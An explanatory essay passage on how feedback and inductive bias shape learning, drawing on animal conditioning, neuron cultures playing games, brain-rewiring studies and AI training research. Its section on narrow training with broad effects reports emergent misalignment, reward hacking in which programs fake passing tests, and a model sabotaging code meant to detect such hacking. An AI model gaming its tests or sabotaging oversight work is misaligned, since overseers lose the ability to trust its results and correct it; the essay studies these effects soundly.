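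### Animals that drifted away from the reward

Keller and Marian Breland, two of Skinner's former students, were among the first to run into trouble with conditioning. They trained animals for a living, and by 1961 they had conditioned more than 6,000 of them, from 38 species, for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. Much of this work went well, but *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) described cases that did not.

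The Brelands wanted a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. It quickly learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go, and would rub the coin against the inside of the box and pull it out again. When they asked for two coins per reward, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

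Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first a pig did this quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, because on the way it would drop the coin, push it with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough to eat. The problem developed in pig after pig, and making the animals hungrier made it worse.

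The Brelands noticed that the intruding behaviour was always one the species uses to handle food. Pigs root in the ground, and a raccoon can remove a crayfish's shell by rubbing it. The Brelands called this pattern "instinctive drift". It is hard to reconcile even with the weak version of the plug-in brain picture, in which the learner's initial state matters less as experience accumulates, because the pigs started out doing what the reward favoured and moved away from it with practice.

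The Brelands' evidence is a set of anecdotes from their business, with no control groups and no count of the pigs. But David and Harriet Williams found something similar under controlled conditions in 1969. They lit a small disc shortly before giving pigeons food, and withheld the food whenever a pigeon pecked the disc. The pigeons still pecked on many trials, losing the food each time.

One likely explanation is that anything that regularly comes before food becomes a signal for it, and animals treat such signals partly as if they were food. This would explain why the pigs' trouble appeared only after long training, and why hunger made it worse. On this account, the pigs' behaviour is consistent with the general learning claim, because a pig links coins with food by a general process that Hartley would have recognised, but the trainer's reward doesn't determine what the pig does with a signal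 for food.

Another of the Brelands' exhibits shows a different weakness in the feedback claim. They gave chickens food for standing on a platform for about 15 seconds. More than half of the birds began scratching at the platform, and about a quarter developed other habits, such as pecking at spots. A bird could make over 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day. Scratching earned a bird no more food than standing still, so the reward cannot explain why so many birds scratched.

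### Which cues can warn of which harms

The best-known evidence against the feedback claim came from radiation research. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that John Garcia and his colleagues found that low doses made rats drink less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, while the rats drank normally from glass in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste the rats had come to dislike.

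In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink water sweetened with saccharin from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. The experimenters then made some rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several sessions, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

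This crossover rules out some simple explanations. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, when only one cue is present, the change in the strength of an association is

ΔV = α × β × (λ − V)

Here V is the present strength and λ (lambda) is the maximum strength the consequence will support. The speed of learning depends on α (alpha), which measures how noticeable the cue is, and β (beta), which measures how effective the consequence is. If rats learn more about taste than about light when the consequence is illness, then α must be larger for taste, because β and λ are the same for both cues. If they learn more about light when the consequence is shock, then α must be larger for light. Both can't be true, so to fit the results the model needs a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and consequence.

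Suppose, using invented figures, that the combined rate is 0.5 for taste and illness but 0.02 for taste and shock, and that λ is 1. After one trial, the associations' strengths are 0.5 and 0.02. After ten, they are 0.999 and 0.18, so an experimenter who stopped there might think the link between taste and shock almost unlearnable. After 100 trials, however, its strength is 0.87. A rat with these rates has a bias rather than a limit, in the sense of the coin example. Real rats are probably similar, since Domjan notes that other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste paired with shock, though under very different conditions.

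The 1966 experiment had no control groups, a serious flaw that textbooks rarely mention. The rats might not have learned any association, because illness might simply make a rat wary of unfamiliar tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist, but neither was detectable six hours later. In 1981 they published an experiment that took account of these effects. Every rat in the main groups received one shock and one bout of illness, a day apart, but only one of these followed the cue. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before shock and a taste that had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate light with illness or taste with shock.

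Adult rats could have learned from a lifetime of meals that upset stomachs follow food and not flashes of light, which would fit the feedback claim. So Domjan and his colleagues tested one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the feel of a cardboard floor replaced the light and noise. The pups learned to avoid the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock, but not the reverse. Learning in the womb could in principle explain this, though Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible.

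That makes the effect well supported, although Domjan counts fewer than a dozen studies of the full crossover, about half of them by his own group. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the original paper, and that some reviewers complained of too many treatments and others of too few.

### Preparedness and the defence of general laws

In 1970, Martin Seligman generalized Garcia's results, proposing that evolution has prepared animals to associate some events, left them unprepared to associate others, and made them "contraprepared" for a third group, which they learn to associate only with great difficulty. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described vomiting about six hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. The sauce still tasted foul to him 13 years later, but he developed no aversion to steak or to the white plates. His aversion to the sauce persisted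 even though he had learned that a stomach bug was going around.

Robert Bolles made a similar argument about actions in the same year. Rats can learn to jump out of a box to avoid a shock after being shocked only once or twice, yet some fail to learn to press a lever to avoid it in several thousand trials. Bolles proposed that fear restricts an animal to a few innate defence reactions, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. An animal can quickly learn to avoid danger through one of these reactions, but pressing a lever is not one of them, and freezing prevents it.

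Fanselow (2018) argues in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* that evolution fixed the form of defensive reactions, while experience mostly determines what triggers them. Rats freeze after the first shock of their lives because they have learned, in a single trial, to fear the box where it happened. A rat that is shocked the moment it enters the box doesn't freeze, because it has had no time to take in its surroundings. An observer who sees a rat freeze after its first shock can easily mistake this very fast learning for an inborn response to shock.

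Fear of snakes is another example. Susan Mineka found that rhesus monkeys born in the wild were terrified of snakes, while those born in her laboratory were not. The laboratory monkeys soon became afraid if they watched another monkey react to a snake, even on television. Mineka then edited the film so that the monkey seemed frightened of a flower. Monkeys that watched this version learned very little fear of flowers, although the monkey on screen showed the same fear.

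Some psychologists replied that the general laws of learning could explain all of this. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 6 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, explains that many of the odd features of taste aversion were later found in other kinds of conditioning, and that theorists expanded the general principles to cover them. Honeybees show some of the same effects as rats, pigeons and people, even though their brains evolved separately. Timberlake (2001) went further towards reconciling the two sides by proposing that supposedly general laboratory results depend on learning that suits each species' way of life.

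Damianopoulos argued that the usual evidence doesn't compel belief in biological constraints, because an animal can fail to learn for other reasons. This is a fair objection to the story of the rats and the lever, since many things can go wrong in a training box. He also raised it against Garcia and Koelling's crossover, where I think it is weaker. The 1981 experiment showed that rats could learn about each cue and from each harm, and that learning depended on how the experimenters paired them.

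The general laws of learning can probably survive, but only with parameters that differ between species and between pairings. Rozin and Kalat (1971) rejected even this version, arguing that the laws of learning about food need not apply to learning about anything else. On either view, feedback alone does not decide what is learned. Two animals given the same cue and the same punishment can learn different things because they started with different learning rates.

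### Neurons connected to Pong and Doom

Experiments on rats and pigs use a whole evolved brain. Researchers at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, and several universities tried something closer to a literal plug-in brain, which they called DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they grew cortical neurons, from either mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong.

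Eight electrodes stimulated the culture with pulses whose location and rate encoded the ball's position. Software read the electrical activity in other regions of the dish and moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active. This arrangement was unrelated to anything in the cells' past.

A dish of neurons has no hunger and no reward system, so the team had to decide what could count as feedback. They used the free energy principle, a theory by co-author Karl Friston, which implies that a living system acts to make its input less surprising. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode therefore delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

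The main test covered 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the last fifteen.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 | Yes |
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 | Yes |
| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42 | No |
| A dish with fluid but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38 | No |

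The human neurons performed worse than the empty dishes at first and slightly better than the mouse neurons by the end. In further experiments, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback and found that the cultures needed structured feedback on their own actions to improve.

The word "sentience" in the title caused most of the argument. The team defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is much less than most people mean by it. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other researchers replied in the same journal that the experiment supported neither sentience nor intelligence as scientists usually understand these terms. This dispute was largely about words and did not affect the finding that rallies got longer.

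The design of the feedback matters more for the feedback claim, because the signals for a hit and a miss differed in more than predictability. After a hit, the neurons received roughly ten pulses in a short burst, each on every electrode at once. After a miss, they received roughly twenty irregular pulses spread over four seconds. The burst might strengthen whichever connections had just been active, as Hebb's rule suggests, while the longer irregular stimulation might disturb them. The neurons could then improve without any tendency to avoid surprise. The 239 sessions of real play also came from only 20 cultures, so they were not 239 independent tests. Even so, this is modest evidence that feedback can shape the activity of neurons with no evolved tendencies related to the task, at least enough to beat chance at a very simple game.

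In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons on a chip playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, the chip held about 200,000 human neurons, compared with about 800,000 for Pong. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, said the system "demonstrated adaptive, real-time goal directed learning" (quoted in Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'*). His colleague Alon Loeffler conceded in the video that the neurons play "a lot like a beginner" and often die in the game.

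The documentation that came with the code is more cautious. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes these notes by Sean Cole, the independent researcher who wrote the code. A program on the chip's own hardware stimulates the neurons, counts their spikes and sends the counts to a separate training system that runs conventional neural networks. One of these networks, the decoder, turns spikes into moves in the game. Cole warns that it "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to play the game itself and make little use of the neurons. The fly's body driven by a worm's connectome had the same problem, because a trained converter also sat between the neurons and the movements.

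Cole included settings that let others test whether the cells make any difference. The natural test is to replace the neurons' spikes with random ones and see how far the score falls. Without that comparison, the video can't show whether feedback changed the neurons or only the software around them.

### Why one reward fits many policies

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test of the feedback claim because they have no instincts about food and a programmer can record every reward. But feedback still leaves much of what they learn undetermined because of how training scores a policy.

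Take the simplest case, in which the learner's choices don't affect which situations it meets next. Its average reward in training is

J(π) = Σ d(s) × r(s, π(s))

π (pi) is the policy, s is now a situation (not the learner's initial state), d(s) is how often that situation comes up in training, and r is the reward for what the policy does in it. Σ means adding up over all situations. If a situation never comes up, d(s) is zero, and the policy's choice there has no effect on the total. For example, a learner might face 20 situations with two possible actions in each. If 15 of them occur in training and each has one right answer, the other five can go either way, so 2⁵ = 32 policies share the top score. This is the same problem as the untasted berry, with reward in place of taste. When two actions earn the same reward in training, as with the scratching chickens, even more policies tie.

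*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies. The agents were rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agents still dodged the obstacles expertly, but they often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

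The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "run to the end" required the same moves and earned the same reward, so something other than the reward must have favoured running to the end. This was presumably an inductive bias, since "keep going right" is an easier rule for a network to learn than "find the small yellow object".

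Better feedback helps. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and lies away from the end in 2 per cent of the training levels. A policy that always misses those coins averages 9.8, while one that goes for the coin can average 10. Training can now act on this small difference. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to pursue it. The networks were tiny by today's standards, but the reasoning about scores doesn't depend on their size.

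Chance can also decide which of the policies a network learns. In 2020, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen published an experiment in which they trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT on the same examples to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentences similar to the training examples, every copy got between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent correct. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

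The strong version of the picture predicts that all 100 copies will behave alike, but they did so only on the kind of sentence covered in training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Today's language models start this sort of training from a much richer initial state, because their developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text. The developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further to change how they respond. Recent experiments show that a little feedback on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects the feedback didn't cover.

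In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model a set of open-ended questions on other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned, an effect they named emergent misalignment. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

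In a control important to the feedback claim, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The training rewarded the same outputs as before, but the broad misalignment did not appear.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that a network can learn a bad habit in one subject without behaving badly in others. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and added a penalty for any change in behaviour on other subjects. The models then gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. This narrow solution was harder to reach than the broad one, in which the models behaved badly on other subjects too. The broad solution fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change in the weights, and when the team removed the penalty and continued training, the models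 drifted towards it. Both solutions satisfied the feedback, but the network's inductive bias, as shaped by earlier training, favoured the broad one.

The effect also occurs with harmless behaviour. Later in 2025 Betley and other colleagues fine-tuned a model to use nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in that century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. In the text these models first learn from, old bird names tend to appear alongside other signs of the period, just as secretly harmful code probably appears alongside other signs of bad intentions. That may be why a model learns the whole pattern when the feedback favours one part of it.

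These experiments used examples chosen to bring the effect out. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effect can also arise in reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Automatic tests checked the model's programs, but on some tasks the model could cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a program could shut itself down in a way that made the tests appear to have passed. The team had first given the model documents that described such tricks. At about the same time as the model learned to use them in training, its behaviour worsened in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

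The team then repeated the training with an extra instruction that hacking was acceptable in this setting and would help the researchers understand their tasks. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases and received the same reward for it, but it generalised very differently, and its other misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

This technique is called inoculation prompting. Daniel Tan and colleagues had demonstrated it in a simpler case in October 2025. They fine-tuned a model on answers in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. During training, they added an instruction that the model always speaks Spanish. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered in capitals but in English.

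Their explanation resembles Rosenblatt's rule, in which the weights change in proportion to the error, t − y. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability 0.05 on its own and 0.95 when instructed to. If the right answer is in Spanish, the error is 0.95 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. With the instruction, training has almost nothing left to correct, so the model's general tendency to speak Spanish hardly changes. The instruction doesn't mention the capitals, so they still produce a large error and a lasting change. Reinforcement learning uses a different formula, but similar reasoning could apply to a model that hacks because its instructions permit it.

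In the formula B = F(s, m, w, f, t), an instruction belongs to w, the world in which the learner receives its feedback. It isn't feedback itself because it doesn't depend on how well the model does. The strong version of the picture keeps the world the same, so the Anthropic result isn't a strict counterexample to it. The result does count against the claim that feedback decides what is learned, because rewarding an action doesn't determine what the learner learns from the reward.

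If a learner can find a good solution, feedback determines how well it performs in the conditions where it receives that feedback. MacDiarmid and his colleagues tried to repair the misaligned model with standard safety training based on ratings of its answers in ordinary conversation. The model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in some tasks where it had to act on its own. The pigs show that performance can decline even during training when an innate response competes with the rewarded one.

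More experience doesn't necessarily close the gap, contrary to the weak version of the picture. If a situation never comes up in training, d(s) stays at zero however long the training lasts. A million more levels of CoinRun with the coin at the far end would still not train the network to look for the coin anywhere else.

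## Nervous systems given new inputs, limbs and hosts

A direct way to test whether a nervous system can adapt to any body is to change what it is connected to. Experimenters have turned animals' eyes upside down, sent signals from the eye into parts of the brain that normally handle sound, and exchanged brain tissue between species. People have also worn devices that add a sense or a limb. Some of these nervous systems adapted within minutes, and others never did.

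### Upside-down eyes and crossed nerves

The best-known failures to adapt come from experiments that Roger Sperry, an American neurobiologist, began around 1940. Many biologists then believed that growing nerves connected fairly indiscriminately and that use turned the connections into working circuits. Sperry rotated the eyes of adult newts by 180 degrees without cutting the optic nerve. When he held food above a newt, it lunged downwards, and when he held it in front, the newt turned backwards. The newts were still making these mistakes months later. Turning a rotated eye back restores normal behaviour, which suggests that the brain had not adapted at all.

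Newts and frogs can regrow a cut optic nerve, which mammals can't. Sperry's 1956 *Scientific American* article *The Eye and the Brain* reports that if a newt's optic nerve is cut and its eye rotated, the nerve grows back and the newt sees upside down. Frogs given the same operation also aimed 180 degrees off target. The regrowing fibres returned to their original targets, even though they had a chance to form more useful connections and missed flies gave the frogs clear feedback. Sperry proposed that each fibre and its target carry matching chemical labels, an idea known as the chemoaffinity hypothesis.

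He got similar results in rats. In some, he swapped the muscles that raise and lower the foot, or the nerves that supply them, and the rats kept lowering the foot when they needed to raise it. In others, he redirected the sensory nerve of one hind foot into the pathway for the other. A shock to the right foot then made the rat pull up its left. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* repeats a remark by the embryologist Viktor Hamburger that Sperry had refuted the favourite theories of both his sponsors while still working under them. One sponsor, Lashley, had argued that brain tissue is largely interchangeable.

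These experiments are strong evidence that a nervous system can't sort out every set of connections, but they mostly concern its lower parts. The rats' reflexes run through the spinal cord. Newts and frogs aim with the optic tectum, the midbrain counterpart of the superior colliculus in mammals. When Sperry crossed the nerves to monkeys' arm muscles, the monkeys partly relearned to bend and straighten the arm. Surgeons now treat some paralysed hands by reattaching the tendon of a wrist-bending muscle so that the muscle straightens the fingers instead, and adult patients learn to use the muscle in its new role. In 1897 the psychologist George Stratton spent eight days wearing a lens that turned his view upside down. He reached in the wrong direction at first, but by the end he could move about fairly easily. He could also reason about the change, which newts presumably can't do.

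Even frogs may be more adaptable than Sperry thought. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, a review of research on developing senses, reports that frogs can eventually correct the wiring and locate objects properly again. In tadpoles of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus*, the connections that link the two eyes' maps can also shift after an eye rotates, until the maps line up. That shift alone would not correct a frog's aim, because the maps can line up and still give the wrong location, but it shows that chemical labels don't determine every connection.

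### Extra and missing eyes in tadpoles

Tadpoles can also make some use of eyes their ancestors never had. If an experimenter grafts the bud of a third eye onto a tadpole's head, the new eye's fibres compete with those of the normal eyes for space in the tectum. The fibres sort into stripes, one set for each eye, much like those in animals whose two eyes send signals to the same area. Frogs don't normally have these stripes, so evolution can't have selected a plan for them, and general rules about how fibres compete must be enough to produce them.

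*Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* grafted an eye towards the rear of blinded tadpoles. The researchers gave some of the tadpoles a drug that makes nerves grow out of the graft, and placed them above a pattern that rotated at 18 degrees a second. After 15 minutes, they checked whether each tadpole was swimming in the direction of the rotation.

| Tadpoles | Swimming with the pattern |
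|---|---|
| Normal | 80% |
| Blinded, no graft | 38% |
| Blinded, grafted eye, no drug | 32% |
| Blinded, grafted eye and drug | 57% |

The drug-treated tadpoles closed a little under half of the gap between blind and normal animals. The graft did not help without the drug, so the brain could not use the new eye until enough nerve fibres had grown from it. The biologist Michael Levin, who works on these grafts, told BioTechniques' *Heads or tails* that he wants to understand how far brains can learn to control "widely different bodies". He planned to move nostrils and tails next, to see whether this flexibility extends beyond vision.

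Making the change early doesn't guarantee success. *Bilateral Retinofugal Pathfinding Impairments Limit Behavioral Compensation in Near-Congenital One-Eyed Xenopus laevis* (Forsthofer, Gordy and colleagues, 2024) describes tadpoles that had lost one eye as embryos. Fibres from the remaining eye took irregular routes, and some ended on the same side of the brain as the eye, where they don't normally go. These errors limited how well the tadpoles' behaviour compensated for the missing eye. Evidently, both eyes must be present to guide the fibres normally.

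### Vision in the auditory cortex

The uniform cortex hypothesis implies that the area for sound would process sight if it received signals from the eyes. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets, whose nerve fibres from the eyes are still growing into place. They damaged the fibres' usual targets and cut the input from the ears to the auditory part of the thalamus. Some fibres from the eyes then grew there instead, and the thalamus passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

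In 1990 Anna Roe, Sur and colleagues reported that these ferrets, as adults, had a two-dimensional map of the visual field in their auditory cortex. In a normal ferret, this area has an orderly map in only one direction, for pitch. The group later found neurons there that responded to edges at particular angles. Neurons with similar preferences sat close together, as in visual cortex, but they were arranged in a less orderly way than in normal visual cortex, and the connections within the area kept some of their usual auditory layout.

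To test whether the ferrets could see with this cortex, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only the left side of the brain, which receives the right half of the view. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, and showed the light only on the left, where the normal side of the brain would process it. When the light later appeared on the right, the ferrets usually went to the spout for lights, responding to signals passing through the auditory pathway as they would to a light.

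Vision on the rewired side was less sharp. The cortex may not be the cause, because the fibres that had grown into the auditory relay were mostly a thin type that carries coarse information. Another experiment published in 2000 supports this interpretation. Douglas Frost and colleagues rewired hamsters in a similar way, and the animals learned to tell visual patterns apart about as well as normal hamsters. Those without an auditory cortex could not, so rewired hamsters needed that cortex for the task.

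This is the best animal evidence that different areas of cortex can do similar work. It doesn't test LeCun's prediction about a scrambled optic nerve, because fibres from neighbouring points on the ferrets' retinas still arrived roughly side by side. The ferrets' cortex received a new kind of input, but they kept their own eyes, head and legs, so they did not have to control a new kind of body.

### Cortex moved to a new place

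Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary moved the cortex instead of the nerve fibres. A rat's touch cortex contains clusters of cells called barrels, one for each large whisker. Visual cortex has none. In 1991 they reported transplanting visual cortex from late-stage rat embryos into newborn rats, in place of touch cortex. Fibres from the thalamus grew into the transplant, and it developed barrels.

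The barrels show that the tissue's fate was still open and that incoming fibres helped to determine it. However, Schlaggar and O'Leary examined the anatomy and did not test whether the rats could feel anything with the transplanted tissue. The tissue's fate may also have been only partly open. In the same year, Mary Barbe and Pat Levitt transplanted tissue that would normally have joined the limbic cortex, an area involved in emotion and memory. Tissue taken on the twelfth day of a rat's embryonic development acquired the chemical identity of its new surroundings, but tissue taken two days later kept its original identity. Some properties of cortex are therefore settled before birth, while others can still change afterwards.

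### Quail brains in chicks

Transplants between species can show whether a behaviour transfers with brain tissue. In the 1980s Evan Balaban, Marie-Aimée Teillet and Nicole Le Douarin replaced parts of the developing brain in chick embryos with the same parts from Japanese quail embryos. They operated on about the second day of incubation, before the tissue contained any working circuits. After the birds hatched, the team gave them testosterone so they would crow early. A quail breaks its crow into separate notes, while a chick's crow is more continuous. Some of the chicks with quail tissue crowed in the quail's rhythm.

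Balaban later traced parts of this behaviour to different brain regions. Quail tissue in the midbrain changed the timing of the notes, while quail tissue in the lower brainstem gave a chick the quail's way of moving its head as it crowed. A bird could have either feature without the other. In 2001 he and his colleagues reported that a transplant could also make chicks prefer the calls of a mother quail.

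These birds are a serious problem for the strong version of the plug-in brain picture. They had chick bodies and lived as chicks do, but they behaved differently because their brains started out different. The experimenters moved the tissue before it had any experience, so early tissue isn't necessarily blank. The results fit Byrnes's division of the brain well, because the important tissue lay mainly in regions he assigns to the steering subsystem, the brain's built-in teacher. A chick that prefers a quail's call has, in effect, received part of a quail's steering subsystem.

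Cortical tissue seems to bring less of its own behaviour with it. In 2022 a Stanford group led by Sergiu Pașca grew small pieces of human cortical tissue from stem cells and put them into the touch cortex of newborn rats. The tissue grew and connected with the rats' brains, and moving a rat's whiskers made the human neurons fire. The researchers then used light to activate the human neurons just before offering water, and the rats learned to lick when the neurons became active. Human cortical cells can therefore join a circuit for whiskers, which people don't have, though the rest of each brain, including the parts that moved the tongue, was the rat's own.

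### Swapping fish in a simulation

In *Variability in locomotor dynamics reveals the critical role of feedback*, Uyanik, Sefati and colleagues (2020) fully exchanged brains and bodies, but only on a computer. Glass knifefish hide in tubes and swim forwards or backwards to stay inside if the tube moves. The team filmed three adults while a motor moved the tube back and forth. Waves travel inward from both ends of a long fin under the fish's belly, and the fish changes its thrust by shifting the point where they meet. The position of that point therefore records the brain's commands over time, and the team marked it by hand 18,000 times.

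From these recordings they fitted two equations for each fish. One described the body, meaning how the fish moves when its fin shifts. The other described the controller, meaning how the fin shifts in response to the gap between fish and tube. Some features of the bodies differed about twofold between fish, but measures of how the fish followed the tube differed by only 15 to 20 per cent.

The team then paired each controller with the bodies of the other two fish, which made six mismatched pairs. Their behaviour varied less than that of the real fish did between trials. When the team removed sensory feedback from the models, the variation at slow speeds rose far above that level.

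The reason lies in a standard formula from control theory:

G = PC / (1 + PC)

G is the fraction of the tube's movement that the fish copies, P is how strongly the body responds to a command, and C is how strongly the controller responds to a gap. For very slow movements, G equals PC/(1 + PC). The fitted values give the first fish a PC of 1.13, so its G is 0.53. The second fish's body moves about 1.53 times as fast for the same shift in the fin. With the first fish's controller in that body, PC rises to 1.72 and G to 0.63. The 53 per cent increase in the body's response raises G by only 19 per cent because a body that responds more strongly closes the gap sooner, and a smaller gap produces a weaker command.

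NJIT's *Simulated 'Frankenfish Brain-Swaps' Reveal Senses Control Body Movement*, a press release about the study, claims that the fish "quickly compensated" for the mismatch. Their controllers stayed fixed throughout, though that wording could suggest learning. Sensory feedback corrected each movement as it happened but did not change the learner, as the feedback claim requires it to. The simulation therefore shows how an animal can cope with a somewhat different body without learning.

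The tolerance has limits. Noah Cowan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "not any random brain would work". Every suitable controller they found had to respond more strongly to fast changes than to slow ones. All three fish belonged to one species, had the same kind of fin and performed one simple task. Uyanik and colleagues think the brain must also have slower ways of tuning its controllers to the body, perhaps in the cerebellum.

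The formula also helps to explain why Sperry's animals did so badly. If an eye is upside down, the correction has the wrong sign. Each turn towards a target makes the target appear to move further away, so the animal turns more. Sperry saw this in fish with a rotated eye, which swam in circles. Sensory feedback can compensate if the body responds too strongly or too weakly, but it increases the error if the body responds backwards, unless the brain learns to reverse the command.

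### New senses for people

In 1969 the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the vibrations, so the sitter felt the shape in front of the camera as a pattern on the skin. People blind from birth learned to recognise simple objects and, with more practice, faces. They began to perceive objects in front of them only when they moved the camera themselves. If somebody else moved it, they just felt patterns on their backs.

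This technique, called sensory substitution, works in adults, but it produces rather poor vision. Later devices delivered the pattern to the tongue. In a 2001 test, users had an average acuity of about 20/860, meaning they could make out at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can make out at 860. Two people who practised for nine hours doubled their acuity. The device has far fewer contact points than the optic nerve has fibres, so the device, rather than the brain, may have limited users' acuity.

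Eagleman's company makes wristbands that turn sound into vibrations for deaf people. According to Elizabeth Svoboda in *Book Review*, his book *Livewired* argues that brain regions specialise in kinds of task, whichever sense supplies the information. He also accepts that plasticity drops sharply with age.

Other devices give people information they never had. *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* describes training with a belt that vibrates on whichever side faces north. Brain scans taken during a navigation task showed that long-term use had changed activity in areas for touch and in areas that combine several senses. The researchers think these areas were combining the belt's signals with vision. The changed activity is compatible with that idea but doesn't show what the areas were computing.

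Some new inputs need almost no adaptation. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to add a gene for a human light-sensitive pigment to the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys born red-green colour-blind. About twenty weeks later, the monkeys could tell apart colours they had always confused. Eagleman's "Potato Head" model would predict this result, though the new signal travelled along existing nerves into a visual system that already compared other colours.

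The cochlear implant is by far the most successful of these devices. It converts sound into electrical pulses and delivers them through up to about 22 electrodes to a nerve with roughly 30,000 fibres. With some months of practice, most adults who lost their hearing after learning to speak can understand speech through an implant, at least in quiet places. The implant sends high and low sounds to the same ends of the inner ear as normal hearing does, so its signals reach the brain in a familiar arrangement.

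Age matters much more for people who have never heard. Anu Sharma and colleagues measured how quickly the auditory cortex responded to sound in children deaf from birth. Response times usually became normal in children who received an implant before about age three and a half, but often remained slow in those who received one after age seven. People born deaf who receive their first implant as adults rarely learn to understand speech by sound alone.

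### An extra thumb and a pair of wings

The designer Dani Clode created the Third Thumb, a robotic digit that straps to the side of the hand next to the little finger. The wearer moves it by pressing on sensors under the big toes. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Clode, Tamar Makin and colleagues reported that people who trained with it for five days learned to hold several objects in one hand and to build a tower of blocks while doing arithmetic. Brain scans showed that the patterns of activity for their natural fingers had become less distinct from one another.

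In a later test at a science exhibition, Clode and colleagues let 596 people aged 3 to 96 try the thumb. About 98 per cent could use it to move objects within the first minute, so success probably doesn't depend on extensive rewiring. The wearers already had good control of their toes and, like Yudkowsky's people at a console, only had to learn what each press would do.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual flying experience changes neural responses to seeing wings*, gave 25 people virtual wings. Participants wore virtual reality headsets and learned to fly by moving their arms, which controlled the wings. They had to stretch the wings on the downstroke to gain lift and fold them on the upstroke to reduce drag. They had four half-hour sessions in a week, and could see the wings only in the first five minutes of each. By the end, they flew through 75 per cent of the rings in a test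 course, up from 45 per cent after the first session. Their sense of controlling the wings rose from 5.1 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale.

Before and after the training, the team scanned the participants' brains while they looked at pictures of wings, body parts and other objects. The team focused on the occipitotemporal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that responds strongly to pictures of bodies. After training, it responded more to wings than before, relative to the other pictures. In the right half of the brain, its patterns of activity for wings had also become more like those for arms. The team measured this similarity by training a program to tell the two patterns apart and taking the percentage of the time it was wrong.

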